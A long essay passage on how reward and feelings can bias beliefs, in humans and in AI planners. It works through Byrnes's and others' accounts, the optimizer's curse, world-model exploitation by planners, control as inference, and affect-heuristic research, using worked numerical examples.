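Scott Alexander proposes a different explanation in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. He agrees that the visual cortex can't learn from reward in the ordinary way, or it would learn not to recognise lions. But he thinks the line between seeing and acting is fuzzy. Turning your head toward a yellowish blob is an action, but you do it to find out whether the blob is a lion. Opening a budgeting program when you suspect you owe tax is similar, and many people put it off.

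Alexander speculates that the brain handles novel matters such as taxes and politics partly in regions that learn from reward and partly in regions that don't. If reward trained the whole process, you could convince yourself that you had paid your taxes, and no letter saying otherwise could change your mind. If it trained 5% of the process, it might teach you only to avoid checking. He thinks reward could also affect how much people change their minds when they learn an unwelcome fact, and whether they make excuses for it. Reward would then distort beliefs directly to a small degree, which Byrnes's account doesn't require.

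Several readers disputed that learning from reward would make anyone blind to lions. One of them, Fox, argued that reinforcement learning compares actions given the situation you are in. If there is a lion, running away is better than staying, and an agent that maximises reward has to believe the lion is there before it will run. Others argued, as Byrnes's reader had about Ned and the spider, that the harm from missing a danger would teach the brain to see it. On this view, people leave tax letters unopened because they really do hate opening them, or because the consequences arrive too late to teach them anything.

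Alexander answered with the example of a man who buys Bitcoin and checks the price every day. A green upward arrow makes him feel clever and rich, and a red downward one makes him feel foolish and poor. He never sells, so misreading the arrow wouldn't harm him later, yet he doesn't start to see red arrows as green. Like Byrnes's child with the report card, he gets his reward from what he reads. The example is a good answer to the claim that perception stays accurate because errors have bad consequences later. It doesn't prove that reward can't affect perception. Alexander allows that reward might train the visual cortex only in its broad principles, so that it couldn't change how the man sees the arrow without damaging the rest of his vision.

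Another reader, Gabriel, who had trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments, suggested that the brain learns from anything important, good or bad, and uses value only to choose among actions. This would explain why people remember terrible events so well. He locates motivated reasoning in the choice of which thoughts get attention, which depends on

probability of being right × value if right

Suppose Mira is 70% sure that Tom winced because of the cumin, and learning this is worth 1 to her because she can change the recipe. She is 20% sure that he has toothache, and learning that is worth 10 because it would mean her cooking wasn't to blame. Multiplying probability by value gives the cumin 0.7 and the toothache 2, so she spends most of the evening thinking about the toothache, even though both of her probabilities may be right.

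The unopened letter is the best case for comparing Alexander's theory with Byrnes's. Both explain why people don't open it. But if reward also trained part of the system that interprets the letter, as Alexander proposes, people who did open it should sometimes misread a demand for money as a refund, or at least as a smaller demand. They seem much more likely to read it correctly and then find a reason to put off dealing with it. That favours Byrnes's theory, though an effect too small to change how people read a printed number could still change how they interpret a friend's remark.

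### Wentworth's two planners

*Why Motivated Reasoning?*, a post by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, opens with someone playing the computer game Civilization at 10 p.m. He knows he should go to bed, but he tells himself that this turn isn't a natural stopping point and that half an hour won't matter. Wentworth thinks this counts against the common view that motivated reasoning evolved to help people persuade others, since nobody else is involved. People also invent excuses when an apology would clearly serve them better.

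Wentworth suggests that the brain evaluates plans in two ways. An older system looks for whatever will feel good soon, while a newer one considers reputation and the long term. The older system treats the newer one like any other obstacle, and tries out thoughts until one lets the game continue. He thinks this is a harmful side effect of a useful recent change, and that evolution has not had time to fix it.

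Byrnes replied that motivated reasoning needs no more special explanation than people's inability to fly. A brain that searches for thoughts that seem good will learn to avoid unpleasant possibilities by not thinking about them. In his view, involuntary attention is a makeshift remedy, because anxiety and itches stop people from ignoring certain problems. He also questioned whether the bias is recent, since nobody seems to know whether dogs and mice have it. If they do, Wentworth's explanation is much less appealing.

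Wentworth's account also has trouble explaining gamblers. A reader objected that someone who overrates his next lottery ticket gets no obvious short-term benefit, unless the belief is itself a benefit. Byrnes's account can easily explain this gambler, because the thought of winning is pleasant and stays in mind. It also explains the Civilization player without assuming two planners, so it seems better than Wentworth's, although its breadth makes it harder to refute.

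Some of the bias may not depend on pleasure. *Backchaining causes wishful thinking* argues that the brain builds a chain of beliefs the same way it builds a plan, by working backwards from a goal and looking for something that makes each step possible. To plan how to put a stick in a termite mound, you need to find a way to do it, but you don't need to list every way it could go wrong. When people form beliefs this way, they look for support rather than refutation. Five steps that each have a 60% chance of being true may all seem acceptable, but if they are independent, the chance that all five are true is only about 8%.

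This explanation predicts that people will be biased toward whatever they are trying to establish, even if it is dull or unwelcome. *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* reports something close to this in simple visual decisions with little emotional content. When people were confident in a choice, their brains processed later evidence more strongly if it agreed with that choice. Being right may be pleasant, so the result doesn't rule out reward as a cause, but it shows that one-sided processing is weak evidence that a person wants the conclusion to be true.

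### Learning from imagined scenes

So far, the agent's thoughts have affected its conclusions, but its model has learned only from what it sensed. If the model also learned from imagined scenes as if they were real, the agent would be choosing some of its training data whenever it chose what to think about.

Imagination alone would not push Mira's model toward what she wishes. If the model gives Tom a 30% chance of smiling, and he has that same chance of smiling in each dinner she imagines, her belief will stay at 30% on average. It may wander in either direction, because a few imagined smiles in a row would make the next one more likely.

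Reward changes this by determining which scenes she dwells on. Suppose she replays each imagined smile twice as often as each imagined wince, and after each round her model adopts the frequency of smiles in those replays. The odds of a smile double every round. Her estimated probability of a smile rises from 0.30 to 0.46, 0.63, 0.77 and, after the fourth round, 0.87, though Tom has eaten nothing. If she is anxious and dwells on winces instead, the odds halve each round, which reinforces her fears.

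Learning from real dinners limits the distortion. If half the scenes she learns from are real and half are imagined with the same preference for smiles, her belief settles at about 0.47. If only a tenth are imagined, it settles at about 0.32. The risk of distortion is greatest for events she rarely experiences but often imagines, such as a job interview or a reunion with an old friend.

A reader of Wentworth's post described a related mistake in planning. One way to plan is to imagine many courses of action, keep those that turn out well, and learn to act the same way. Suppose someone imagines 100 evenings and stays up playing Civilization in half of them. They are tired the next day after 40 of the 50 late nights and 10 of the 50 early ones. They then keep only the 50 evenings that left them rested. In 40 of these they went to bed on time, so the policy correctly learns to go to bed on time.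 But the 10 remaining late nights also left them rested, so a world model trained on the same selection would conclude that staying up never makes them tired. Selecting for good outcomes should therefore change the policy but not the world model's predictions. The reader suspects that the brain sometimes fails to keep the two separate.

Switching off the world model's learning during imagination prevents both mistakes, and Dreamer 4 does this by freezing its world model during imagined practice. A frozen model can still be wrong, but imagining pleasant outcomes can't make it less accurate. Freezing the model doesn't make the agent search fairly, though. Mira could learn nothing from her daydreams and still plan a dinner without considering how it might go wrong.

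People need to learn some things by thinking. Someone who works out from a timetable that she will miss the last train needs to remember that conclusion, even though she hasn't missed the train yet. It would be safer to store such conclusions along with their source. If Mira had imagined Tom's smile a hundred times, she would then treat this as a fact about how she spends her evenings rather than as a hundred actual smiles.

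## Choosing actions by predicted reward

Mira can expect too much of her next dinner simply because she compares several plans and picks the one that looks best. This can happen even if she learns only from prediction errors, gathers her evidence fairly, and gives equal thought to every outcome.

Suppose she is choosing among ten menus that would all go equally well, each with a true value of 0. Her model's estimate for each menu is 0 plus an independent random error from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but she picks the menu with the highest estimate, which on average is about 1.54 above the menu's true value.

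*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. The average disappointment is 0.85 with three options and about 2 with thirty. In a correction to the paper's simulations, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. A good option can then rank first without being overestimated.

Mira's wishes don't cause the errors. If she wanted to spite Tom and picked the menu with the lowest estimate, she would expect −1.54 and again get 0. Reward affects only which of the ten estimates she acts on, but that is enough to bias the chosen estimate in a predictable direction.

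The Bayesian remedy is to distrust every estimate in proportion to how noisy it is. If the true values of menus vary around an average m with variance τ², and her errors have variance σ², she should replace each estimate with

m + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m)

In the example all menus are equally good, so τ² is 0 and every estimate shrinks to 0. If the menus' true values varied as much as her errors, with both variances equal to 1 and m equal to 0, she should halve each estimate. The highest of her ten estimates would average about 2.18 before the correction and 1.09 after it, and the menu she chose would be worth 1.09 on average. She would choose the same menu either way, because the correction shrinks all the estimates in the same proportion. If her estimates for unfamiliar dishes were noisier, the correction would shrink those more, and she might choose a different menu.

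Experience also corrects her estimates, because she will try a menu that she overrates. But whichever menu then looks best is probably overrated as well, so she may have several disappointing dinners before her estimates are any good. Someone planning a wedding dinner can't learn this way, because there is only one dinner.

### Planners that find a model's mistakes

A machine planner may compare thousands of plans, which makes the problem worse. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studies this problem in LeWorldModel, whose loss contains no reward, and in two other models that predict future embeddings. The main planner starts with 300 random sequences of actions and keeps the 30 whose predicted endings come closest to a picture of the goal. It then draws 300 new sequences resembling those 30 and repeats the process for 30 rounds.

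In one task, the agent had to pass through a door between two rooms. The researchers carried out the planner's current plan after every round to see whether it worked. With DINO-WM, one of the other models, the plans solved 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. With LeWorldModel, on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, the success rate fell less, from 68% to 64%.

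The optimizer's curse explains the decline. Early in the search, the candidate plans differ greatly in quality, so a plan with a higher predicted reward is usually better. Later, the plans are fairly similar, and the model's errors largely determine which one has the highest predicted reward. In the two-room task, about 85% of a predicted difference between two plans was real at round 10, but only 44% at round 20.

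Tian and colleagues traced the errors in that task to faulty training data. In the recorded video, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions showed it moving only one. The model learned from both and underestimated by half how far each action moves the agent. The planner then found plans with oversized actions that reached the goal in the model's predictions but not in reality. Reward did not cause the model's error, which became optimistic only when the planner chose plans that relied on it.

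The model's predicted distance to the goal was also barely better than chance at distinguishing plans that failed from plans that worked, because the planner had already selected all of them for their short predicted distances.

One common remedy is to train several models and penalise plans on which their predictions disagree. This raised success in the two-room task from 39% to 61%. It works to the extent that the models make different mistakes, and models trained on the same faulty recordings will share some. Tian and colleagues designed a check that did better, reaching 76%. They trained a small network to estimate, from two successive embeddings, the total movement commanded by the actions between them. The planner penalises a plan if the movement estimated from the predicted embeddings doesn't match the planned actions. Further training on corrected positions raised success to 82% without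 any check.

The planner can also act, look at the result and plan again. The ordinary planner solved 88% of the two-room problems when it could plan a second time and each search stopped after 10 rounds. The check added almost nothing there, but in the cube task it raised success with replanning from 70% to 81%.

Penalising uncertain plans is a form of pessimism that can make an agent pass over better options. Suppose Mira scores each dish by its average estimate minus the spread of her estimates. A familiar soup at 6, give or take 0.5, gets 5.5, while a new curry at 7, give or take 2, gets 5. She makes the soup, and if she always scores dishes this way, she may never find out how good the curry is. Tian and colleagues' check brought no significant gain where the planner was already sound, and in one block-pushing task success was 52% with it and 67% without. Collecting fresh data is the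 better remedy when mistakes do little harm, since trying the curry would give Mira an actual result in place of a doubtful estimate.

Only a near-perfect model removes the problem entirely. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that actually earns more reward. The paper proves that if the agent has a rich enough set of policies to choose from, exploitability is essentially unavoidable unless the model ranks all of them correctly. The proof shows only that a reversed pair exists, and a particular planner might never have to choose between those two policies. The paper also derives a limited planning horizon within which an agent can avoid a relaxed version of the problem.

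### Assuming success and asking what led to it

A planner can also assume that the agent succeeded and infer which actions it probably took. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes this approach, known as control as inference. It treats success as an event whose probability is proportional to exp(reward), then uses the ordinary rules of probability to infer the actions. This works well in a deterministic world, because the action sequences with the highest reward become the most probable.

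Chance breaks it. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1, or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should refuse it. Before considering reward, the agent treats the two actions as equally likely. Weighting each outcome by exp(reward) gives

sure reward: e¹ ≈ 2.7

gamble, win: 0.05 × e¹⁰ ≈ 1,101.3

gamble, lose: 0.95 × e⁰ = 0.95

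Given success, the probability that the agent won if it gambled is 1,101.3/(1,101.3 + 0.95), or about 0.999, and the probability that it gambled is 1,102.3/(1,102.3 + 2.7). The agent therefore takes the gamble about 99.8% of the time.

The assumption of success was meant to give information about the action, but it also gives information about luck. Someone who hears that a friend came home from the casino rich should conclude that the friend won, but not that the next visitor will win. Levine describes the fault as an agent assuming it has some control over the world's dynamics, the probabilities with which one situation leads to another. Such an agent plans as though it could prevent the bad outcomes of a risky action.

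His solution is to hold the dynamics at their predicted values and let the assumption of success change only the actions. The chance of winning stays at 0.05, and the agent weights each action by exp(average reward), which is e¹ ≈ 2.72 for the sure reward and e⁰·⁵ ≈ 1.65 for the gamble. It now gambles about 38% of the time. This rate is still high because the method deliberately keeps some randomness in the agent's choices to help it explore. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would reduce the randomness and lower the rate to about 0.7%. Without the fix, larger rewards would make the agent even surer of winning.

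The tilt has almost the same form as the one Eysenbach and colleagues trained into their model. But this model still assigns winning a probability of 0.05, and the overconfidence appears only when a planner adds the assumption of success.

### Sequence models that aim for a high return

Engineers have built agents that plan in this way. One is the Decision Transformer, a sequence model similar to a language model. It learns entirely by predicting the next action in recorded games from the situation and the total reward that followed. To use it as an agent, someone enters a high total reward and lets it carry out the action it predicts.

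Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that such an agent can fail however much data it has. In their simplest example, one action always earns 1, and another earns 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. A third action is also a losing gamble. The recorded players chose each action equally often. Of the games that ended with exactly 1, two-thirds came from the safe action and one-third from the lucky half of the gamble. An agent that aims for 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and earns

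(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

on average. The predictions are perfectly correct about the recorded games. Mira would make the same mistake if she asked herself what she had usually cooked on evenings when Tom smiled, and forgot that on some of them he had arrived in a good mood.

Paster and colleagues prove that aiming for an outcome works reliably only if knowing the outcome would not change the model's predictions of how the world responds to the agent's actions. Levine's fix enforces this condition. Their method sorts the recorded games into groups that contain as little information as possible about luck, and labels each game with the average reward of its group. The agent then aims for a high average. In the gambling game, it earned the maximum of 1.0, compared with −0.02 for the ordinary method. In Connect Four, with an opponent who plays partly at random, it scored 0.99, compared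 with 0.80 for the ordinary method. The fault had been easy to miss because most standard benchmarks involve little chance.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes two more faults of agents built from prediction. One arises when the people in the data knew something the data doesn't record. For example, an expert trader might always know whether a stock will rise. The records show that she profits every time she buys and every time she sells, but not how she knew. A model trained on them correctly predicts that her next trade will make money. When the model chooses the trades itself, it picks between buying and selling at random and still predicts a profit, because it treats each trade as evidence that whoever chose it knew what the stock would do.

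Language models may do something similar. If a model guesses that a paper's author is called Maxwell, the guess becomes part of the text it is continuing. In its training data, people who wrote such statements often had reason to, so the model may go on to treat the guess as established.

Douglas and colleagues tested this fault with a padlock that opens when 15 switches are in the right positions. In the training games, experts knew the whole code, though five of the positions changed from game to game. The trained model had to guess those five, and after guessing, it predicted that the lock would open. The researchers then trained it on its own attempts, with the failures marked as failures. A measure of the gap between its predictions and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but the model still didn't know the five positions and opened the lock about as often as before, roughly 17% of the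 time.

The other fault makes an agent too cautious, because it predicts its future as if it would play like an average recorded player. Suppose a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always earn a reward, while starting with a heart earns the same reward half the time. If the recorded players chose at random, only a quarter of those who started with a diamond won, compared with half of those who started with a heart. A model that assumes success therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, although it would play the remaining rounds perfectly if it did.

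Training the model on its own winning games gradually corrects this. The odds of starting with a diamond double with each round of training, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this leads to the best policy in games of this kind. In their experiment with noughts and crosses, the average score of a model playing first rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds.

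### Active inference

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, challenges the separation of belief from desire. According to the theory, the brain reduces the mismatch between its predictions and the world either by revising the predictions or by acting to make them come true. On this account, a hungry rat predicts that it will be fed and presses a lever to fulfill that prediction.

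Preferences therefore enter the model as expectations. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* gives outcomes a prior probability that rises with their reward, and describes an agent who "believes that her actions will lead to *good* outcomes". In the usual form, the probability is proportional to exp(β × reward), where β sets the strength of the preference. With β = 1 and the rewards of 0, 1 and 10 from the earlier gamble, the agent assigns a probability above 0.999 to receiving 10 before it chooses an action.

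Active inference looks like wishful thinking by design, because it biases the agent's model of the world toward preferred outcomes. Control as inference instead keeps the model accurate and adds success as a separate variable. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) draw this contrast in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*.

Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that a single prediction can't serve as both a belief and a desire. To reach for a mug, an agent of this kind predicts that its hand is already on the mug, and gives little weight to contrary sensations until its reflexes have moved the hand. But people watch their hands as they reach, and correct the movement if something knocks it off course. To do this, they must represent where the hand is as well as where they want it. Yon and colleagues also point to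 people with addictions who expect no pleasure from a drug but still feel compelled to take it.

Defenders of the theory reply that the models do contain desires, under another name. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, accept that models of movement may not contain desires, but point out that models of decisions have terms that correspond to what the agent wants and how strongly it wants it. Notation may have added to the confusion. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) points out that researchers often write P(o) both for the outcomes an agent prefers and for those it predicts, although the two usually differ.

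The gamble supports this reply. In Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues' *The anatomy of choice*, agents choose actions that minimise the divergence between the outcomes they desire and the outcomes they can attain. If q is the probability of an outcome under a plan and p is its probability under the agent's preferences, the divergence is the sum of q ln(q/p) over the outcomes. It is about 9.0 for the sure reward and 9.3 for the gamble. The agent prefers the sure reward because the probability of winning under q is still only 0.05. Its "expectation" of receiving 10 acts as a goal and does not change that forecast.

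Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum object that once such a theory distinguishes beliefs from desires, it resembles reinforcement learning and loses the simplicity of explaining everything by prediction. Some defenders would rather keep that simplicity, and Krupnik's *Born to act* (2025) argues that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary. But to turn down bad gambles, an agent needs a forecast that its preferences don't affect, whatever the theory calls the two parts. Friston and colleagues list an optimism bias among the natural consequences of their account, so preferences may still affect forecasts even in models of decisions.

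### False beliefs and false answers

Querying a model without specifying success can often show whether it contains a false belief or only produced a false prediction because of how the planner used it. Queried this way, the gambling agent's model correctly predicts that the gamble pays 5% of the time, so the error came from the planner's query. Eysenbach's model would fail this test because it predicts that the puck will drift toward the robot's arm even when no planning is involved.

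Other cases are mixed. The two-room model's belief about how far actions move the agent is false but neutral, and it led to an overestimate of reward only through the search. The trading model's belief that trades make money is true of the expert's trades but false of the model's own, so asking whether the belief is true requires specifying who is trading.

False answers can also turn into false beliefs if the agent stores them. Mira might remember that one of her menus was worth 1.54 and forget that she had picked it as the best of ten noisy estimates. If her model then learned from this number as though it had come from a real dinner, her beliefs would become too optimistic, and so would her answer to a plain question. MuZero faces a version of this risk because its training targets include values from its own search.

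Byrnes's man with the coconut can think of using a rock by assuming that the coconut will open. But to judge the plan, he has to drop that assumption and ask what usually happens when someone hits a coconut with a rock. If he keeps assuming that the coconut opens, he will also picture a clean hit and an uninjured thumb.

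## Feelings as evidence about the world

An agent's world model can make predictions that depend on what the agent likes, even when the agent queries it without assuming success. This can happen if the agent's likes and dislikes are among the data the model learns from. In *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes argues that human brains work this way, because valence both determines which thoughts are kept or discarded and is one of the many sensory signals that the world model learns to predict.

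Mira's model therefore predicts both whether Tom will smile and how good it will feel to think of him. If she expects to enjoy thinking about his visit but dreads it instead, the model learns from the error, just as it learns from an unexpected wince. Reward hasn't changed the learning rule, so any resulting distortion is indirect. But the model may now use her fondness for Tom as evidence when predicting facts about him.

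The brain might not need a separate sense to detect its own feelings. Mira could work out that she likes Tom from how often she thinks of him and how readily she answers his calls, and she could still use that feeling as evidence.

### Concepts that include a feeling

People form concepts by grouping things that seem similar, and Byrnes thinks that how people feel about things is part of the similarity. This is obvious with words like "pest" and "roadblock", which people rarely apply to something unless they dislike it. It is easier to miss with "cult", which someone may use to mean a group he dislikes that is tight-knit and has a shared ideology. Byrnes sees nothing wrong with this unless the speaker also insists that the word describes the group independently of anyone's feelings. People often do insist on that, and Byrnes notes that checklists for identifying cults don't include the group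 being bad.

Two people can also attach different feelings to the same word. If one likes religion and the other dislikes it, they have somewhat different concepts of it and may misunderstand each other. Someone who likes religion but dislikes Scientology may say that Scientology isn't really a religion, because it doesn't seem to belong with the others.

Byrnes's example of "talented" is closer to an ordinary factual question. Two people want to judge Ahmed's skill as a ballet dancer and nothing else, but they find this hard because talent is something people generally feel good about. Suppose Mira scores dancers on skill and on how much she likes them. Her typical talented dancer scores 8 for skill and 6 for liking, and her typical untalented dancer scores 4 and 0. Ahmed's skill is 7, but he was rude to her, so his score for liking is −4. If she puts him in the nearer group, measuring distance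 by adding the squared differences, she gets

distance from talented: (7 − 8)² + (−4 − 6)² = 101

distance from untalented: (7 − 4)² + (−4 − 0)² = 25

and calls him untalented. On skill alone the distances would be 1 and 9, and she would call him talented.

Whether Mira now believes something false depends on how she uses the word "untalented". If she calls Ahmed untalented but still expects him to land a difficult jump, she understands his dancing accurately but describes it oddly. If she infers from the word that he will fall, her dislike has distorted a prediction. Watching him dance would correct it, if she is willing to go. Byrnes adds that people can learn to allow for this tendency, and may even overcorrect and rate someone they dislike too highly.

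### When a feeling is good evidence

A feeling can be evidence about the world. Byrnes asks whether a fleep is an example of a floop, telling the reader only that he likes fleeps and dislikes floops. Those feelings are weak but real evidence that the answer is no. Good qualities also tend to occur together. If a company makes excellent mufflers, its tyres are probably good too.

This is partly because people learn their likes and dislikes from such patterns. Byrnes imagines a world where murderers tend to wear purple shirts. People there would come to dislike purple shirts, and someone who felt uneasy about a stranger in purple would be responding to a real correlation, even if she had forgotten where the unease came from.

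Suppose Mira is judging whether a new colleague is competent, and thinks the chances are even. In her experience, she gets a good feeling about 70% of competent people and 40% of others. If she gets a good feeling about him, her probability that he is competent should become

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.64

If she doesn't, it should fall to about 0.33.

If she knows that sunshine caused the feeling, she should not change her estimate, because she would have felt just as good about an incompetent colleague. Often she won't be sure of the cause. Suppose that on a fine day the weather alone gives her a good feeling half the time, whoever she is with. She would feel good about 85% of competent people and 70% of incompetent people, so the feeling should raise her estimate only to about 0.55. Flattery is not evidence of competence if competent and incompetent people flatter her equally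 often. If incompetent people flatter her more often, the pleasure of a compliment should lower her estimate.

She could also count the same evidence twice. Say the colleague gives a good talk, which justifies raising her estimate from 0.5 to 0.64, and she likes him because of the talk. If she treats the liking as separate evidence of equal strength, her estimate will rise to 0.75. That higher estimate may make her like him more, and counting the feeling again would raise it to 0.84. This can happen in Byrnes's picture of the brain because valence depends partly on thoughts that the world model helped to form, so some of what the model receives as a sensation results from what it already believed.

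*Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), by the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, examines whether people allow for the causes of their moods. In one experiment, 61 students described a recent happy or sad event in vivid detail and then rated their satisfaction with their lives. In another, the researchers interviewed 84 people on sunny or rainy days. People in a good mood reported more satisfaction than people in a bad one. But a bad mood did not lower people's ratings if they attributed it to something irrelevant to their lives as a whole.

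This suggests that people had been using their mood as information. According to a rival theory, sad moods lower satisfaction by bringing sad memories to mind. Schwarz and Clore (2003) recall that they deliberately favoured this theory in their first experiment by having students dwell on a sad or happy event. If the memories alone had been responsible, giving students a different explanation for their mood should not have reduced its effect on their satisfaction.

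Data Colada, a blog that scrutinises behavioural research, concludes that the existing data are "overwhelmingly inconsistent" with the earlier finding that current weather affects reported life satisfaction. It adds that this doesn't refute the theory that people use moods as information. Sunshine may have too little effect on people's moods, or people may already allow for that effect.

A model trained only on prediction error can learn such allowances on its own, as long as its data eventually include the true outcomes. If Mira later sees how competent her colleagues are, her model can learn that good feelings on sunny days predict competence less well than good feelings on dull days.

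### Judging risks and benefits

The halo effect is the use of a general good or bad impression to answer more specific questions. For example, someone who likes Amazon will probably think it less likely to be breaking antitrust law than someone who dislikes it. Researchers who study judgements of risk call much the same thing the affect heuristic, where "affect" means feeling.

The best-known evidence comes from Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. People tend to think that risky technologies bring little benefit and that beneficial ones carry little risk. The researchers argue that actual risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together, because society would ban something that was very dangerous and nearly useless. To explain the mismatch, they propose that people base both judgements on their overall feeling about a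 technology.

In their first study, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and alcoholic drinks. About half had to answer each question within roughly five seconds, leaving little time for analysis. For each item, the researchers checked whether students who thought it riskier also thought it less beneficial. The average correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 under pressure and 0.07 without. When the researchers instead correlated each student's ratings across the items, leaving out two extreme ones, the averages were −0.45 and −0.33, and the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

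The second study tested whether information about risks changes people's judgments of benefits, and the reverse. Finucane and colleagues asked 213 American students to rate nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short passage about each, and rate them again. Each student read only about high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits. Among students who read that the risks of nuclear power were low, the average risk rating for nuclear power fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage gave no information about benefits.

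Individual responses were less consistent. The passages changed the intended rating only half the time. When they did, the other rating changed as the affect heuristic predicts in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second study with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Reading that a technology was risky lowered its benefit rating by about 1 point, and reading that it was safe raised it by about 0.7. Reading about high benefits lowered the risk rating by about 0.6. But reading about low benefits did not raise the risk rating, although a general bad feeling about the technology should have raised it. They suggest that passages about low benefits may arouse little feeling, or that people know that technologies with few benefits are seldom very risky.

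Byrnes accepts that the effect is real but doubts the explanation. People love discussing whether things are good or bad, so they often assume a question is about that. Some people who were asked how beneficial food preservatives are to society may have instead answered how good preservatives are overall. If so, the passage on safety gave them a sensible reason to raise their answer, and the apparent bias came from misunderstanding the question.

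Finucane and colleagues had considered a similar explanation of earlier results, that people deliberately work out the net benefit whichever question they are asked. Time pressure should make such calculation harder, yet it strengthened the effect. This is strong evidence against the idea that people were calculating, but weaker evidence against Byrnes's view that hurried people are especially likely to misread the question. Efendic and colleagues also mention that people may take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. They point out that neither their study nor the original showed that feelings caused the change.

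Researchers could help decide between these explanations by asking a more specific question, such as how many people natural gas kills in a year, which is hard to mistake for a question about whether gas is good. If reading about the benefits of gas lowered that estimate too, feelings would be a more plausible cause, and people's beliefs about the world would have changed. The published ratings can't show whether people's beliefs changed or only their answers.

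### Wishful thinking without a faulty learning rule

If people treat feelings as evidence, and their feelings depend on what they want, they can end up believing what they want without any fault in how they learn. *Bayesianism and wishful thinking are compatible* (Melnikoff and Strohminger, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) develops this idea into a formal model. Two groups of people who start with the same beliefs and see the same evidence, but have opposite goals, reach opposite conclusions by correctly applying Bayes' rule. This is possible because having a goal gives people extra information, in the form of feelings that outsiders don't share. In the model, people update their beliefs in response to the affective prediction error, the difference between how they expected to feel and how they do feel.

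An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Mira's choir is auditioning tenors, half of whom are good. When she hopes a tenor is good, she feels better than she expected during 90% of good auditions and 60% of poor ones. When she hopes he is poor, perhaps because a friend wants the place, the figures are 50% and 20%. She has hoped for each result equally often, so overall she has felt better than expected with 70% of good tenors and 40% of poor ones. Her model has learned these overall rates and does not take her hopes into account.

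Suppose many people with the same experience hear the same good tenor. Each raises her probability that he is good from 0.50 to 0.64 if she feels better than expected, and lowers it to 0.33 if she doesn't. Among those who hope he is good, 90% feel better than expected, and the average probability rises to about 0.61. Among those who hope he is poor, only half do, and the average falls to about 0.48. The two groups heard the same singing and calculated correctly, but their average beliefs moved in opposite directions.

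Melnikoff and Strohminger report support for their model from five studies. Borghi and Shankar (2025), in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, call the evidence compelling. They fully reproduced the results of the first two experiments after rewriting some analysis code that seemed incomplete. The findings of the first three held when they included participants originally excluded for failing attention checks. They could not find the data for the fourth experiment and could only partly reproduce the fifth. These checks used the existing data, so a test with new participants would be stronger.

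The word "compatible" needs a qualification. In the choir example, people go wrong because they use a rule that ignores their hopes. If they used the right rates for what they were hoping, a pleasant surprise would raise the estimate to 0.60 for those hoping that the tenor is good and to 0.71 for those hoping that he is poor, since the second group gets such surprises less easily. With a good tenor, the average belief would rise in both groups, to about 0.56 and 0.55. In general, if people know how their feelings arise, those feelings will on average move their beliefs toward the truth or leave them unchanged, whatever they want. So when opposite goals push average beliefs about the same fact in opposite directions, at least one group is misreading its feelings. It can still be following Bayes' rule, because a correct calculation can start from a false assumption.

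For Byrnes's argument, this means that wishful thinking in people is not by itself evidence that reward acts on the brain's learning rule. A model that learned from prediction error alone could also produce it, most likely where its predictions are rarely checked against outcomes. A simple intervention, similar to Schwarz and Clore's, could help distinguish the two explanations. If experimenters tell people that a feeling comes from their assigned goal, those who had used the feeling as evidence should move back toward their original belief. If reward had changed the belief through the learning rule, this information should make much less difference.

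## Approval as a reward computed from one's own beliefs

Mira's feelings can change what she believes about Tom, and those beliefs can also bring her reward. Approval is therefore a harder test than hunger of whether predictive learning protects beliefs from distortion by reward. A hungry person who persuades herself that she has eaten is still hungry, but if Mira persuaded herself that Tom admired her cooking, no bodily signal would show that she was wrong, and the false belief would bring her as much Approval Reward as a true one.

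The reward can arrive when nothing new has reached the senses, as when someone realises that a remark made an hour ago was a compliment. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain why brains might work this way. The brainstem can detect a large spider in plain view, but no innate circuit can detect one that has crawled behind the sofa. If only visible spiders brought negative reward, people would feel better as soon as they closed their eyes, and they would learn to do so. Byrnes thinks learned assessors solve this by recognising thoughts about spiders and passing the result to the innate reward circuits. Believing a spider is behind the sofa then feels bad too. This removes the incentive to close one's eyes but creates an incentive to believe the spider has gone.

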